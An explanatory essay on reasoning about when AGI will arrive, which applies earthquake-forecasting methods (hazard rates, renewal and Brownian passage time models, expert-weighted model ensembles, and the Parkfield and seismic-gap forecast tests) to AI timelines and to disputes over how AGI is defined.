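# Reasoning about when AGI will arrive under deep uncertainty

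## Arrival times, hazard rates and what counts as AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. OpenAI and several other companies have made building it their stated goal. A government, a firm or a student choosing a career would plan differently if AGI were two years away than if it were forty. Nobody can say when it will arrive, because there is no earlier AGI to learn from and no agreed theory of how much computing power or insight is needed to build it. Well-informed people who have studied the question for years still differ by a decade or more. Forecasters can, however, spread probabilities over future years. Much of the argument is about whether to base those probabilities on the long record of failure to build AGI or on the growth of the money and computing power going into AI. Some people think there is no sound basis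 for any number.

Seismologists cannot date the next large earthquake on a fault, but engineers and the officials who write building codes still need a number. Forecasting AGI is a similar problem, and seismologists' vocabulary applies to it with few changes.

### A spread of dates

A probability distribution over arrival dates gives every future year a share of the total probability, and may leave some for "never". Forecasters summarise this distribution in several ways. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a January 2026 post by the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, defines two common summaries. The mode, or modal year, is the single year the forecaster thinks most likely. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the event has happened. A third summary, the 80% interval, runs from the date by which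 the forecaster gives a 10% chance of arrival to the date by which they give a 90% chance.

Probability curves for arrival dates are rarely symmetrical, so the mode and the median usually differ. AGI that has not arrived yet cannot arrive before today, but delay has no upper limit, so the curve rises fast and then trails off to the right. Suppose a forecaster's median is ten years from now and she thinks in multiples, so she finds a wait a third as long about as likely as one three times as long. One standard curve that fits this view, a lognormal with a spread parameter of 1, has its mode at 3.7 years, its mean at about 16 years and an 80% interval from 2.8 to 36 years. The same forecast therefore puts the "most likely" moment less than four years away and gives odds of about five to one that AGI will not have arrived by then.

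In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project published a probability curve for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. By the philosopher Toby Ord's reading, the curve peaks in 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by that point. Its median is 2030, and its 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Someone could therefore correctly report Kokotajlo's date as either 2028, the peak, or 2030, the median.

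A year of slow progress could widen a forecast that has a long right tail, as the AI Futures Project explained to a reader, even though more data should narrow forecasts on average. Slow progress moves probability into later years, when the group expects computing power and research labour to grow more slowly, so the same amount of remaining progress would take longer.

### From the spread to the hazard rate

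The tools for asking how the odds change with waiting are laid out in USGS's *Calculating Earthquake Probabilities for the SFBR*, a chapter of the US Geological Survey's forecast of large earthquakes in the San Francisco Bay region from 2002 to 2031. Start a clock at t = 0. The density f(t) is the height of the curve at time t. Multiplied by a short interval, it gives the chance that the event falls in that interval. The survivor function F(t) is the chance of no event by time t, which is the area under the curve from t onward. It starts at 1 and can only fall. (Many textbooks write S(t) for this and use F for its opposite.)

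The hazard rate divides one by the other:

h(t) = f(t) / F(t)

The hazard rate h is the chance per unit of time that the event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. The probability density f is also a chance per unit of time, but judged from the start. Human lifespans show the difference. A newborn has a small chance of dying at age 100 (given by f), because few people live that long, but someone who has reached 100 has a large chance of dying that year (given by h).

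Planners usually want the chance over a stretch of years, and they want it for the world they are in, where the event has not happened. If T years have gone by quietly, the conditional probability of an event in the next w years is:

[F(T) − F(T + w)] / F(T)

With a constant hazard of 3% a year, the survivor function is e^(−0.03t), so F(10) = 0.74 and F(30) = 0.41. The chance of an event is therefore 26% within ten years and 59% within thirty. Adding 3% thirty times would give 90%, which is too high because each year's 3% applies only if no event has happened before then. If twenty years pass without an event, F(20) = 0.55 and the chance of one in the next ten years is (0.55 − 0.41) / 0.55, or 26%, the same as at the start. Even this simple model gives a heavily skewed distribution of arrival times, with its mode today, its median 23 years away and an 80% interval from 3.5 to 77 years.

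A model with a constant hazard is time-independent and is usually called a Poisson model. In a time-dependent model, the hazard changes with the time elapsed or with some measured build-up, such as stress on a fault. The table compares the 3% case with two others. In one, the hazard starts at 1% a year and rises by 0.2 percentage points every year. In the other, the hazard is constant but unknown to the forecaster, who gives even odds to 1% and 5%.

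| Annual hazard | Event within 10 years | Event within 30 years | Event in the next 10 years, after 20 without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 3% | 26% | 59% | 26% |
| 1%, rising by 0.2 points a year | 18% | 70% | 45% |
| Constant, either 1% or 5% | 24% | 52% | 19% |

Twenty years without AGI more than double the odds that it arrives in the next ten years under the rising hazard, but lower them when the hazard rate is unknown. Decades without AGI could therefore raise, lower or not change someone's estimate for the next ten years, depending on the model.

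The seismologists let the survivor function F fall to zero because there will always be a next earthquake, but nobody can be sure that AGI will ever arrive. If a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that it never comes, their F levels off at 0.1 and their hazard rate must eventually fall towards zero.

### Chance and ignorance

In the last row of the table, the true hazard rate stays constant while the forecaster's beliefs about it change. She starts with even odds between a rate of 1% and a rate of 5%. Years without AGI are more probable at the lower rate, so after twenty of them her odds are roughly 69 to 31 in its favour. This row involves two kinds of uncertainty. The first is randomness in the year of arrival, which remains even if the rate is known exactly. The second is uncertainty about which rate is correct, which evidence can reduce.

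Forecasters can be unsure which kind of model to use, as well as which numbers to put into it. The experts behind the San Francisco Bay forecast faced this problem, so they ran five models that included different amounts of physics and weighted the results by expert opinion. The models' estimates of the chance of at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more in the region over thirty years ranged from about 0.4 to about 0.9. According to USGS, none of the experts believed that the true figure lay outside that range, and few would have ruled out any value inside it. The range is so wide mostly because the experts did not know how faults behave, rather than because of chance.

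AI forecasters make similar allowances by hand. In a mid-2026 update from the AI Futures Project, one forecaster started with a model that gave a 70% chance that coding would be automated by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, partly to allow for unknown unknowns. His colleague Eli Lifland had made a similar adjustment a year earlier, choosing 2030 when the group's model gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder. Lifland now thinks the later date looks more accurate. These adjustments are sensible, but a different forecaster could have defended larger ones.

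Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on the right model or on the probabilities. The Bay region is a mild case at most, because experts there agreed on a set of models, weights and outer limits. AGI is a much clearer case, because forecasters disagree about which inputs matter, whether the past record is relevant at all, and what event they are forecasting.

### Different milestones, different dates

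Every formula above needs a definite event. The AI Futures Project forecasts several. Its Automated Coder is an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its AGI milestone is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is stricter than the ordinary meaning of AGI, where the comparison is with people in general. Transformative AI is defined by its effects, as AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. An AI could meet the Automated Coder definition and leave most of the economy unchanged, at least for a while.

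The gaps between these events are also uncertain. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 for the Automated Coder and December 2030 for AGI, a gap of about one year. Lifland's medians were early 2032 and January 2035, a gap of about three years. Both men then moved both milestones earlier by roughly a year and a half in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates a different gap. It starts when AI could take over nine in ten knowledge-work jobs and ends when AI clearly outthinks the best human minds in nine fields out of ten. He gives a 25% chance that it lasts less than one year, 50% for less than four and 75% for less than ten.

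The wording of a survey question can shift the median forecast by decades. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites survey results in which AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Machines that beat humans at every task should be able to do every job soon afterwards, so the 69-year gap seems much more likely to be an effect of the questions than a considered view about technology.

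Some forecasts also depend on conditions that a date alone doesn't show. As of its mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project forecasts when a milestone would arrive if development went as fast as technically feasible, which excludes any slowdown by governments. If a slowdown happened, anyone who had read the forecast as an unconditional prediction would have expected the milestone too early.

### Whether AGI is already here

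A hazard rate is conditional on the event not having happened yet, and some people think AGI has already arrived. In February 2026 *Nature* published a Comment by four academics at UC San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argue that current large language models already count. In Erika Johnson's account for the university, they reason that general intelligence can't require perfection or universal mastery, because no individual human knows everything or can do every cognitive task. They sort the kind of evidence people apply to each other into three levels. The first is conversation and basic literacy, the second is expert work such as gold-medal olympiad performance and PhD-level problem solving, and the third is revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few humans ever make. They judge that frontier models have passed the first two levels, and that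 asking for the third confuses general intelligence with superintelligence.

Company leaders took up the claim in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era", though he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. Neither man named a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which adds that no generally accepted test exists. Astra did score highly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments that an AI must work out without instructions. It scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. The foundation that runs the benchmark said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. Toby Walsh of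 the University of New South Wales told Information Age (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026) he was confident that an eight-year-old can do some trivial things that Astra cannot.

These people mostly agree about what the models can do but disagree about what counts as AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that AGI came with the first large language models, which were general though barely articulate. Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI before companies took up the term, said a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and score models on ten equally weighted abilities adapted from human psychological testing. GPT-4 got 27% and GPT-5 got 57%, and both scored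 zero on storing new long-term memories. Those models are old now, and the scores don't directly measure Astra. Aguilera Briones tested a claim that AGI had arrived against several families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim passed only under definitions based on task performance. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so the exact verdicts deserve some caution, but the definitions clearly measure different things.

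Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain, and superintelligence to the clear air above it. Hikers see the cloud from a distance, but as they climb they notice a faint haze, then they can see ten metres, then nine, then eight, and nobody can name the step at which they entered it. The concept of a cloud was still useful, because they knew to bring ropes. It was most useful in the valley, while they were planning, and least useful in the mist at the edge. Ord thinks the mist has begun, though he would set the bar for AGI higher than the *Nature* piece does.

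In a forecasting model, "no AGI yet" is an assumption whose truth depends on the definition of AGI. It holds under the stricter definitions, but under Agüera y Arcas's the survivor function reached zero some years ago, so there is no hazard left to estimate.

Ord chooses to forecast transformative AI, because most plans need to produce results before the world changes that much. He concedes that his examples of it are also vague and that one could happen without the others. They are AI able to take over from humanity if its aims were wrong, half of all people becoming permanently unemployable, and a doubled rate of technological progress. He sees a different problem with a precise test, such as AI that can replace 99% of fully remote jobs. The forecast would then depend on the last 1% of those jobs, some of which might stay with humans for reasons of legal responsibility however capable the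 AI became.

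## Earthquake models with and without memory

A large earthquake is easier to define than AGI, and many faults have produced several, but seismologists still disagree about what a long quiet spell means. Some use the memoryless (Poisson) model, in which the chance of an earthquake stays constant regardless of past ones. Others use a model in which the chance drops to zero after each large earthquake and then grows. For the same fault and the same average interval between earthquakes, one model can give a probability six times as high as the other.

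### The case for a constant rate

Suppose large earthquakes strike a fault at an average rate λ of 0.01 a year, or one per century. To find the chance of at least one in a window of w years, cut the window into n equal slices. If n is large, each slice has a chance of about λw/n of containing an earthquake. In this model an earthquake in one slice has no effect on the others, so the chance that all n slices are quiet is (1 − λw/n)^n. As the slices get thinner, this approaches e^(−λw). The chance of at least one earthquake is therefore:

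P = 1 − e^(−λw)

For a window of thirty years, P is 1 − e^(−0.3), or 26%.

The formula uses only the fault's average rate, so the answer does not depend on today's date. This suits building codes, because a building may stand for fifty years or more and buildings from many different years have to meet the same code. USGS's *Time-Dependent Earthquake Probability Maps* describes constant-rate results as a reasonable basis for building codes and long-term planning. Time-dependent models also require the date of the last earthquake and a measure of how much the intervals between earthquakes vary, and experts agree less about how to use these models. *The 2023 US 50-State National Seismic Hazard Model*, which USGS produced for engineering and public policy, is still time-independent.

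Ignoring the timing of earthquakes also seems to matter less over long periods. Field, Milner and Porter (2025), in *Risk implications of Poisson assumptions and declustering*, simulated California's earthquakes with realistic aftershocks and clusters, then shuffled the times at random to make a constant-rate version. Estimated financial losses differed by up to 32% between the two versions, but the difference was negligible over fifty years. The losses were for a whole state, with many faults at different stages, so the result is much weaker support for using a constant rate on a single fault.

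Another argument for the constant-rate model applies when all anyone knows is the average rate. The USGS working group that made the San Francisco Bay forecast considered the model appropriate in that case, and remarked that it can be seen as "least-informative" or "most-conservative", depending on one's perspective. "Least-informative" is exactly right in information theory, because among all distributions of waiting times with the same mean, the one with a constant hazard has the highest entropy and so adds the least information beyond the mean. "Conservative" is harder to defend, because on a fault that has been quiet for a long time, a constant rate can give a much lower probability than a model with memory.

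Even the least informative model requires an estimate of the average rate. Sornette and Knopoff, in *The Paradox of the expected Time until the Next Earthquake*, point out that the Poisson model is memoryless only if the rate is known in advance. If seismologists estimate the rate from the record, each quiet year adds to the total waiting time without adding an earthquake, so their estimate of the average interval grows. Their forecast then depends on the time since the last earthquake, even though the model assumes the fault's hazard does not. Similarly, the AGI forecaster who was unsure whether the hazard was 1% or 5% a year lowered their estimate after each year without AGI.

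### The case for a build-up

The physical argument against a constant rate goes back to the San Francisco earthquake of 1906 and the geologist Harry Fielding Reid. Plate motion carries the two sides of a fault past each other, but friction holds the fault in place, so the rock on either side bends and stores energy. Eventually the stress overcomes the friction, the fault slips, the rock springs back, and the build-up starts again. Reid called this elastic rebound. *A Physically-Based Earthquake Recurrence Model for Estimation of Long-Term Earthquake Probabilities* (Ellsworth, Matthews and colleagues, 1999) quotes his view that the strain behind the 1906 earthquake had probably been accumulating for 100 years. He expected a very long wait before the next important earthquake on the part of the San Andreas fault that had broken.

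The constant-rate model gives a fault that broke yesterday the same chance of breaking tomorrow as one that has been loading for two hundred years, which is clearly wrong if Reid was right. The Bay working group objected that this leaves out the most basic physics of earthquakes. It also pointed out that earthquakes in the region became much rarer after 1906 and stayed rare for most of the century, presumably because the 1906 earthquake had relaxed the stress across the region.

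Elastic rebound is a persuasive mechanism, but seismologists have not settled how well it describes large earthquakes. In *Long-Term Time-Dependent Probabilities for the Third Uniform California Earthquake Rupture Forecast (UCERF3)*, the state forecast published in 2015, Field, Biasi and colleagues relied mainly on the theory for large earthquakes on known faults. But they acknowledge that the data have been too limited to confirm it definitively for large, damaging earthquakes.

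Seismologists use renewal models to turn Reid's idea into probabilities. In these models, the intervals between large earthquakes are independent draws from the same distribution, so the probability of another one depends only on the time since the last. Utsu, Rikitake and Hagiwara proposed such forecasts in the early 1970s. Researchers tried several standard distributions, such as the lognormal and the Weibull, mainly because their mathematical properties were already known. There was no particular reason to expect any of them to describe a fault.

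### A noisy climb to a threshold

The Brownian passage time model starts from a simplified fault instead. Its developers set it out fully in Matthews, Ellsworth and Reasenberg (2002), *A Brownian model for recurrent earthquakes*. A single number, Y, represents how close the fault is to breaking. Just after an earthquake Y is zero. Plate motion then pushes it up at a steady rate r, while random disturbances push it up or down:

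Y(t) = rt + δW(t)

Here W is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, and δ sets the size of the disturbances. The fault breaks when Y first reaches a fixed threshold, Y*. The earthquake returns Y to zero, and Y starts rising again.

Without noise, every climb would take exactly Y*/r years. With noise, some climbs are fast and some are slow, and Y*/r is the average. Two parameters are enough to describe the resulting spread of intervals. One is the mean interval, µ = Y*/r. The other is the aperiodicity, α = δ/√(rY*), which equals the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their mean. An α of 0 would mean perfectly regular earthquakes, while the intervals in the constant-rate model have a ratio of 1. The probability density for the time of the next earthquake, measured from the last one, is:

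f(t) = √[µ / (2πα²t³)] × exp[−(t − µ)² / (2µα²t)]

When t is small, the exponential term is tiny, so another large earthquake is very unlikely soon after the last. The density peaks before t = µ and then declines gradually.

Instruments show that strain builds up smoothly along faults, so a random walk is an odd description of stress. Ellsworth and colleagues raise this objection themselves and answer that Y is a formal quantity that need not be stress alone. It must also represent irregular stress left over from the last earthquake, fluids moving through the rock and changes in the fault's strength as crushed rock heals. That is a fair defence, but it makes the model less directly physical than it first appears.

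The argument that growing computing power brings AGI closer has a similar structure. Computing power corresponds to the steady loading, and the unknown amount needed for AGI corresponds to the threshold. Seismologists can estimate µ from earlier earthquakes without measuring the threshold. There has been no earlier AGI, so AI forecasters have to estimate the threshold itself.

### A fault that breaks once a century

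If a fault has a mean interval of 100 years and an aperiodicity of 0.5, then in the renewal model its chance of staying quiet for at least fifty years is F(50) = 0.888, and for at least eighty years F(80) = 0.588. If it has already been quiet for fifty years, the chance of an earthquake in the next thirty is therefore (0.888 − 0.588) / 0.888, or 34%. The table repeats the calculation for other waits. In the constant-rate model, every row would have a hazard of 1% a year, a thirty-year chance of 26% and an average further wait of 100 years.

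| Quiet years so far | Hazard per year | Earthquake in the next 30 years | Average further wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | almost 0 | 4% | 90 years |
| 50 | 0.9% | 34% | 57 years |
| 100 | 2.0% | 46% | 47 years |
| 200 | 2.3% | 49% | 44 years |
| Limit for very long waits | 2.0% | 45% | 50 years |

Memory matters most in the first few decades, when the renewal model gives a much lower probability than the constant-rate model. By fifty years, the renewal model gives a higher probability. After a century its probability barely changes, and its hazard never exceeds about 2.3% a year.

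People often call a fault overdue once the quiet spell has lasted longer than the average interval. In this example, about 41% of intervals are longer than the average, so a quiet century is not unusual. A second quiet century raises the chance of an earthquake in the next thirty years by only three percentage points, to about 50%, and the average further wait is still 44 years.

The hazard levels off because a long quiet spell is evidence about Y. A fault that was close to the threshold at year 100 would probably have broken by year 200. If it hasn't, random disturbances have probably kept Y lower than the steady loading alone would suggest. Each quiet year adds loading but also makes it more likely that the fault was further from breaking than expected. Matthews and colleagues show that these effects balance in the long run, so the conditional probability stops changing. The limiting hazard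 is 1/(2µα²), or 2% a year here.

Sornette and Knopoff show that as the time since the last earthquake grows, the expected further wait keeps getting shorter if the right-hand tail of the distribution falls faster than an exponential, but eventually gets longer if it falls more slowly, as with the lognormal. Seismologists can't tell from the data which tail is right, because the difference depends on intervals longer than most they have recorded. The Bay working group found that lognormal and Brownian passage time models gave nearly identical results for its forecast, where elapsed times were less extreme.

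### How regular earthquakes are

The α of 0.5 is an estimate, and the results depend heavily on it. With the same mean interval of 100 years, the limiting thirty-year chance is 81% if α is 0.3 but 26% if α is 0.7, which is almost exactly what the constant rate gives. Seismologists who agree about elastic rebound and the average interval could therefore still disagree about whether a long-quiet fault is unusually dangerous.

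Ellsworth and colleagues estimated α for 37 sequences of repeated earthquakes, from tremors far too small to feel up to magnitude 9.2. The estimates ranged from 0.11 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.44. The sequences were short, usually about six earthquakes, so some of this spread had to be chance. To see how much, the team simulated sequences in which the true α was always 0.5. The simulated estimates varied about as much as the real ones, and the short sequences also biased them downwards. The team therefore proposed 0.5 as a working value for earthquakes of all sizes everywhere.

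The simulation shows that a single value of α could explain the data, but the sequences are too short to rule out real differences between faults. The team also warned that faults in the San Andreas system dominated the sample. The Bay working group allowed for some of this uncertainty by using three values of α, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, weighted 20%, 50% and 30%.

A long wait since the last earthquake can also change the estimates. On the Brigham City segment of Utah's Wasatch fault, earlier researchers had put the mean interval at 1,282 years and the ratio of standard deviation to mean at 0.11. When Ellsworth and colleagues included the unfinished wait, the mean rose to 1,476 years and the ratio to 0.31. Earthquakes on the segment then looked less frequent and less regular, which partly offsets the extra danger from the build-up.

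Some seismologists accept the build-up but reject other parts of the model. Neely, Salditch and colleagues (2022), in *A More Realistic Earthquake Probability Model Using Long-Term Fault Memory*, consider it unrealistic that the probability levels off while strain keeps accumulating. They also question whether an earthquake releases all the strain. In their example, the Mojave section of the San Andreas fault, large earthquakes occur every 135 years on average, and the last was in 1857. For 2022, the constant rate gives a 20% chance over thirty years and the Brownian passage time model gives 34%, which has hardly changed since the 1990s. The 1857 earthquake came only 45 years after the previous one, in 1812, which had followed a gap of 304 years. Neely and colleagues suggest that the 1812 earthquake left some of the strain from that long gap in place, which a model with a full reset rules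 out.

In their alternative, the fault moves up one step each year without an earthquake, and the chance of an earthquake grows with each step. An earthquake moves it down by a fixed number of steps, but not necessarily to the bottom. In a small version with eleven steps and a drop of three, a fault on step 5 has a 40% chance of an earthquake in the next period. If one happens, the fault falls to step 2, where the chance is still 10%. Otherwise it climbs to step 6. This lets the order of past earthquakes affect the forecast, which is impossible if every earthquake returns the fault to the same starting point. The team assumed the rising probability, though, and the Mojave record alone isn't enough to confirm it.

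### Using the size of the last earthquake

The time-predictable model also uses the distance a fault slipped in its last earthquake. A larger slip releases more stress, so the fault should take longer to reload. The expected wait is the distance slipped divided by the rate at which plate motion loads the fault. A fault that slipped 4 metres and reloads at 2 centimetres a year would take about 200 years. The model predicts when the next earthquake will happen but not how large it will be.

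The Bay working group used this model only on the San Andreas fault, because the 1906 earthquake was the only one in the region with a detailed record of how far each part of the fault slipped. The group sampled the slip and the loading rate from ranges of plausible values, then used the Brownian passage time distribution to spread the probability around the expected date.

The group used a different rule, the slip-predictable model, to estimate the size of the next earthquake. In this model, the energy available is whatever has accumulated since the last earthquake. In 95 years the fault had stored enough for an earthquake of about magnitude 7.7. A rupture of its full length, as in 1906, would be about 7.9, so the group judged a repeat unlikely for now. The group wrote that the evidence supported the slip-predictable model more than the time-predictable one, but its members still gave the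 time-predictable model the most weight on the San Andreas fault.

### When nobody knows the last date

A renewal model can be used even when the date of the last large earthquake is unknown, as it is for most California faults. Forecasters used to fall back on the constant rate in such cases. *Time‐dependent renewal‐model probabilities when date of last earthquake is unknown* (Field and Jordan, 2015) showed that a forecaster who accepts a renewal model can instead average over all the possible dates, weighting each as the model implies. For typical parameter values, the result is more than 10% higher than the constant-rate probability once the forecast window is longer than about a fifth of the mean interval.

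On the once-a-century fault, the chance of an earthquake in the next thirty years is 30% under the renewal model when the date of the last earthquake is unknown, compared with 26% under the constant-rate model. Both models produce the same number of earthquakes in the long run, but in the renewal model two earthquakes almost never fall within thirty years of each other, so more thirty-year windows contain at least one.

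Forecasters often know a little more than this. If written records go back H years and contain no large earthquake on the fault, the last one must have happened before then. In terms of the survivor function F, the chance of an earthquake in the next w years is:

P = (area under F from H to H + w) / (area under F from H onwards)

If the once-a-century fault has had no earthquake in 100 years of records, P is 48%. This is slightly higher than the 46% for a fault that broke exactly 100 years ago, because the time since the last earthquake could be longer than 100 years. Field and Jordan found that for the renewal models in common use, a historical record with no earthquakes can only raise the probability. The 2015 California forecast applied their method to faults where the date of the last large earthquake is unknown, assuming that it happened before 1875.

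These corrections are modest, but they show that a forecaster who knows nothing about when a fault last broke can still have good reason to reject a constant rate, which would make that date irrelevant.

### Five models and thirteen experts

The Bay working group used five models rather than trying to choose one: the constant-rate model, the Brownian passage time model, the time-predictable model and two others designed to account for the after-effects of the 1906 earthquake.

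One of the two, the BPT-step model, adjusts Y when an earthquake on a nearby fault changes the stress. If the 1906 earthquake removed 1 bar of stress from a neighbouring fault that gains 0.1 bar a year, that fault needs ten years to regain it. The other, the Empirical model, scales the rate in the constant-rate model to match how active the region has been since 1906, without modelling stress. The long-term record implied 0.031 earthquakes of magnitude 6.7 or more a year in the region, which gives a 61% chance of at least one in thirty years. The Empirical model lowered the rate to 0.018 and the chance to 42%. With the BPT-step model, the average chance was 68%.

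Each member of the group divided one unit of weight among the models, and could divide it differently for each fault. The group then averaged the thirteen sets of weights. The table gives the results for three of the seven fault systems.

| Fault system | Constant rate | Empirical | Brownian passage time | BPT-step | Time-predictable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Andreas | 10% | 18% | 15% | 23% | 34% |
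| Hayward/Rodgers Creek | 12% | 29% | 13% | 46% | not used |
| Mount Diablo thrust | 31% | 40% | 9% | 20% | not used |

Members tended to trust the renewal models more where they had better geological data. On the San Andreas fault, which they knew best, the three models that track build-up got 72% of the weight. On the Mount Diablo thrust, where the data were poorest, the constant-rate and Empirical models got about 70%. Members who doubted the calculations of how the 1906 earthquake changed stress on other faults also shifted weight to these two simpler models.

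They disagreed about what the weights meant. Some thought the models were rival accounts of how earthquakes work, and since physics is the same everywhere, any single run of the forecast should use the same model on every fault. Others thought the choice should depend on how much anyone knew about each fault. The average forecast was the same either way, but choosing models independently for each fault would have narrowed the range of regional probabilities, because high results on some faults would offset low results on others. The group linked the choices as closely as it could and got a range of roughly 0.4 to 0.9, so the width of that range partly reflects how it chose to combine the models.

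The 2015 California forecast had the same difficulty on a larger scale, with 5,760 combinations of models and inputs. Its constant-rate option got a weight of 20% after an informal poll, partly because some participants still considered elastic rebound unverified. Field and colleagues published the lowest and highest results from these combinations instead of a 95% range. They explained that a 95% range would have been misleading because it requires the forecast to include every viable model, and they knew that theirs didn't.

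## How the earthquake models fared against real earthquakes

Seismologists can check a forecast published in advance against the earthquakes that follow. They have now checked several that relied on a build-up of strain, and most did badly.

### Parkfield

The best-known forecast concerned the San Andreas fault near Parkfield, about halfway between San Francisco and Los Angeles. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, on average 22 years apart. In *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, Bakun and Lindh (1985) forecast with 95% confidence that the next one would come before 1993. The National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council, which reviews such claims in the United States, endorsed the forecast. It was the first earthquake prediction the council had approved, according to *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield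 Experiment* (1993). USGS's *September 28, 2004—M 6.0 earthquake captured* describes how more than 100 researchers helped surround the fault with instruments. The earthquake came on September 28, 2004, more than 11 years after the forecast window had closed.

The 95% figure was too high even for someone who believed in regular earthquakes. The five intervals between earthquakes were 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years. Bakun and Lindh put the recurrence interval at 22 years, give or take 3, which is about right for the uncertainty in the average, but the standard deviation of the intervals is about seven years. With a mean of 22 years and the usual aperiodicity of 0.5, the Brownian passage time model gives only a 49% chance of an earthquake between August 1985 and the end of 1992. An aperiodicity of 0.33, which matches the five intervals, raises this to 62%, and a constant rate gives 28%. With an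 aperiodicity of 0.5, about one wait in twelve lasts 38 years or more. The late earthquake is therefore strong evidence against the 95% figure but fairly weak evidence against a build-up. In *The earthquake prediction experiment at Parkfield, California* (1994), the US Geological Survey itself concluded that the studies behind the 95% looked over-simplified.

Some seismologists judge the prediction more harshly. Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, deny that the 2004 earthquake was the predicted one arriving late. They argue that it differed in character from the prediction, and that a simple null hypothesis would have led people to expect an earthquake like it anyway. They also consider the prediction too vague to count as one. Kagan, Jackson and Geller (2012), in *Characteristic Earthquake Model, 1884–2011, R.I.P*,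 found that the many published descriptions of the expected earthquake agreed only that it would be on the San Andreas fault, near Parkfield and of about magnitude 6. By their reading, any earthquake from magnitude 5.5 to 7.5 with a rupture longer than 20 km would have satisfied at least some of the descriptions.

### Counting earthquakes in the gaps

Forecasts for Parkfield can be tested only once every few decades, which is too rarely to show much about how well the models work. The plate boundaries around the Pacific produce several large earthquakes a year, so forecasts for the whole region are much easier to test.

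A seismic gap is a stretch of plate boundary that has not had a large earthquake for a long time. According to the gap hypothesis, gaps are the most likely places to break next, and places that broke recently are relatively safe. In 1979 McCann and colleagues applied the hypothesis to 125 zones around the Pacific. They coloured the most dangerous zones red, the next orange and the least dangerous green, and used other colours where the history was incomplete or the geology unusual.

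Kagan and Jackson (1991), in *Seismic Gap Hypothesis*, checked the map against the more than 40 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or above in the ten years after it was made. They rejected the idea that a long quiet period raises the danger, and found that recently active places had been more hazardous than usual. Nishenko and Sykes, who defended the gap hypothesis, objected to the choice of earthquakes and said the map was meant for magnitude 7.5 and above.

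In *Seismic gaps and earthquakes* (2003), Rong, Jackson and Kagan repeated the test with twenty years of data, from June 1978 to December 1998. They digitised the map so that a computer could assign each earthquake to a zone, and used three sets of magnitude estimates in case the choice affected the result. The table shows their averages for earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more.

| Zone colour | Danger according to the map | Number of zones | Zones with at least one earthquake | Earthquakes per zone |
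|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Highest | 17 | 28% | 0.39 |
| Orange | Second highest | 34 | 52% | 1.15 |
| Green | Lowest | 36 | 44% | 1.13 |

Rong and colleagues counted the zones that had at least one earthquake and could not reject the null hypothesis that zones of every colour were equally likely to have one. McCann and colleagues had only ranked the zones, so Rong and colleagues had to choose probabilities to test the gap hypothesis. They gave orange and green zones a 48% chance of an earthquake in twenty years, in line with the data. If red zones were one and a half times as likely to have an earthquake, the chance that five or fewer of the 17 would have one was about 1 in 3,000. If red zones were twice as likely, it was less than one in a trillion. Raising the threshold to magnitude 7.5 still gave evidence against the map, but it was weaker. The chance of so few red zones having an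 earthquake was 2% if they were one and a half times as likely to have one and 0.1% if they were twice as likely. A much smaller difference between red zones and the others would be harder to rule out.

When Rong and colleagues counted every earthquake, rather than only the first in each zone, red zones had significantly fewer than the others, at a confidence level of 99.6%. This figure is probably too high, because the calculation treats earthquakes as independent and the same paper argues that large earthquakes cluster. In one of the three sets of magnitudes, a single zone in the Philippines had 12 of the 40 earthquakes in orange zones. Even without that zone, the orange rate would be about twice the red rate.

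### Forecasts with probabilities

Nishenko's own forecast, published in full in 1991, was much easier to test. He gave each of about 100 Pacific zones a characteristic earthquake, one of a particular size that the zone was supposed to produce repeatedly. He then used the average interval between these earthquakes and the time since the last one to estimate the probability of another within 5, 10 and 20 years from the start of 1989.

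Nishenko's probabilities implied that 9.2 zones would have a qualifying earthquake within five years, but Kagan and Jackson (1995), in *New Seismic Gap Hypothesis*, found that two did. After ten years, Rong and colleagues added up the probabilities for 98 zones and got an expected total of 17.5 zones with qualifying earthquakes, but the actual number was five. The constant-rate model they used for comparison gave 3.3. They had estimated its rates from a smoothed map of earthquakes between 1977 and 1988, so that it used only information that had been available to Nishenko.

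They then simulated 100,000 ten-year records from each model. Almost none of the records based on Nishenko's probabilities had earthquakes in as few as five zones, while five was an ordinary result under the constant rate. In another test, the exact list of zones that did and did not break was tens of thousands or millions of times more probable under the constant-rate model, depending on the earthquake catalogue.

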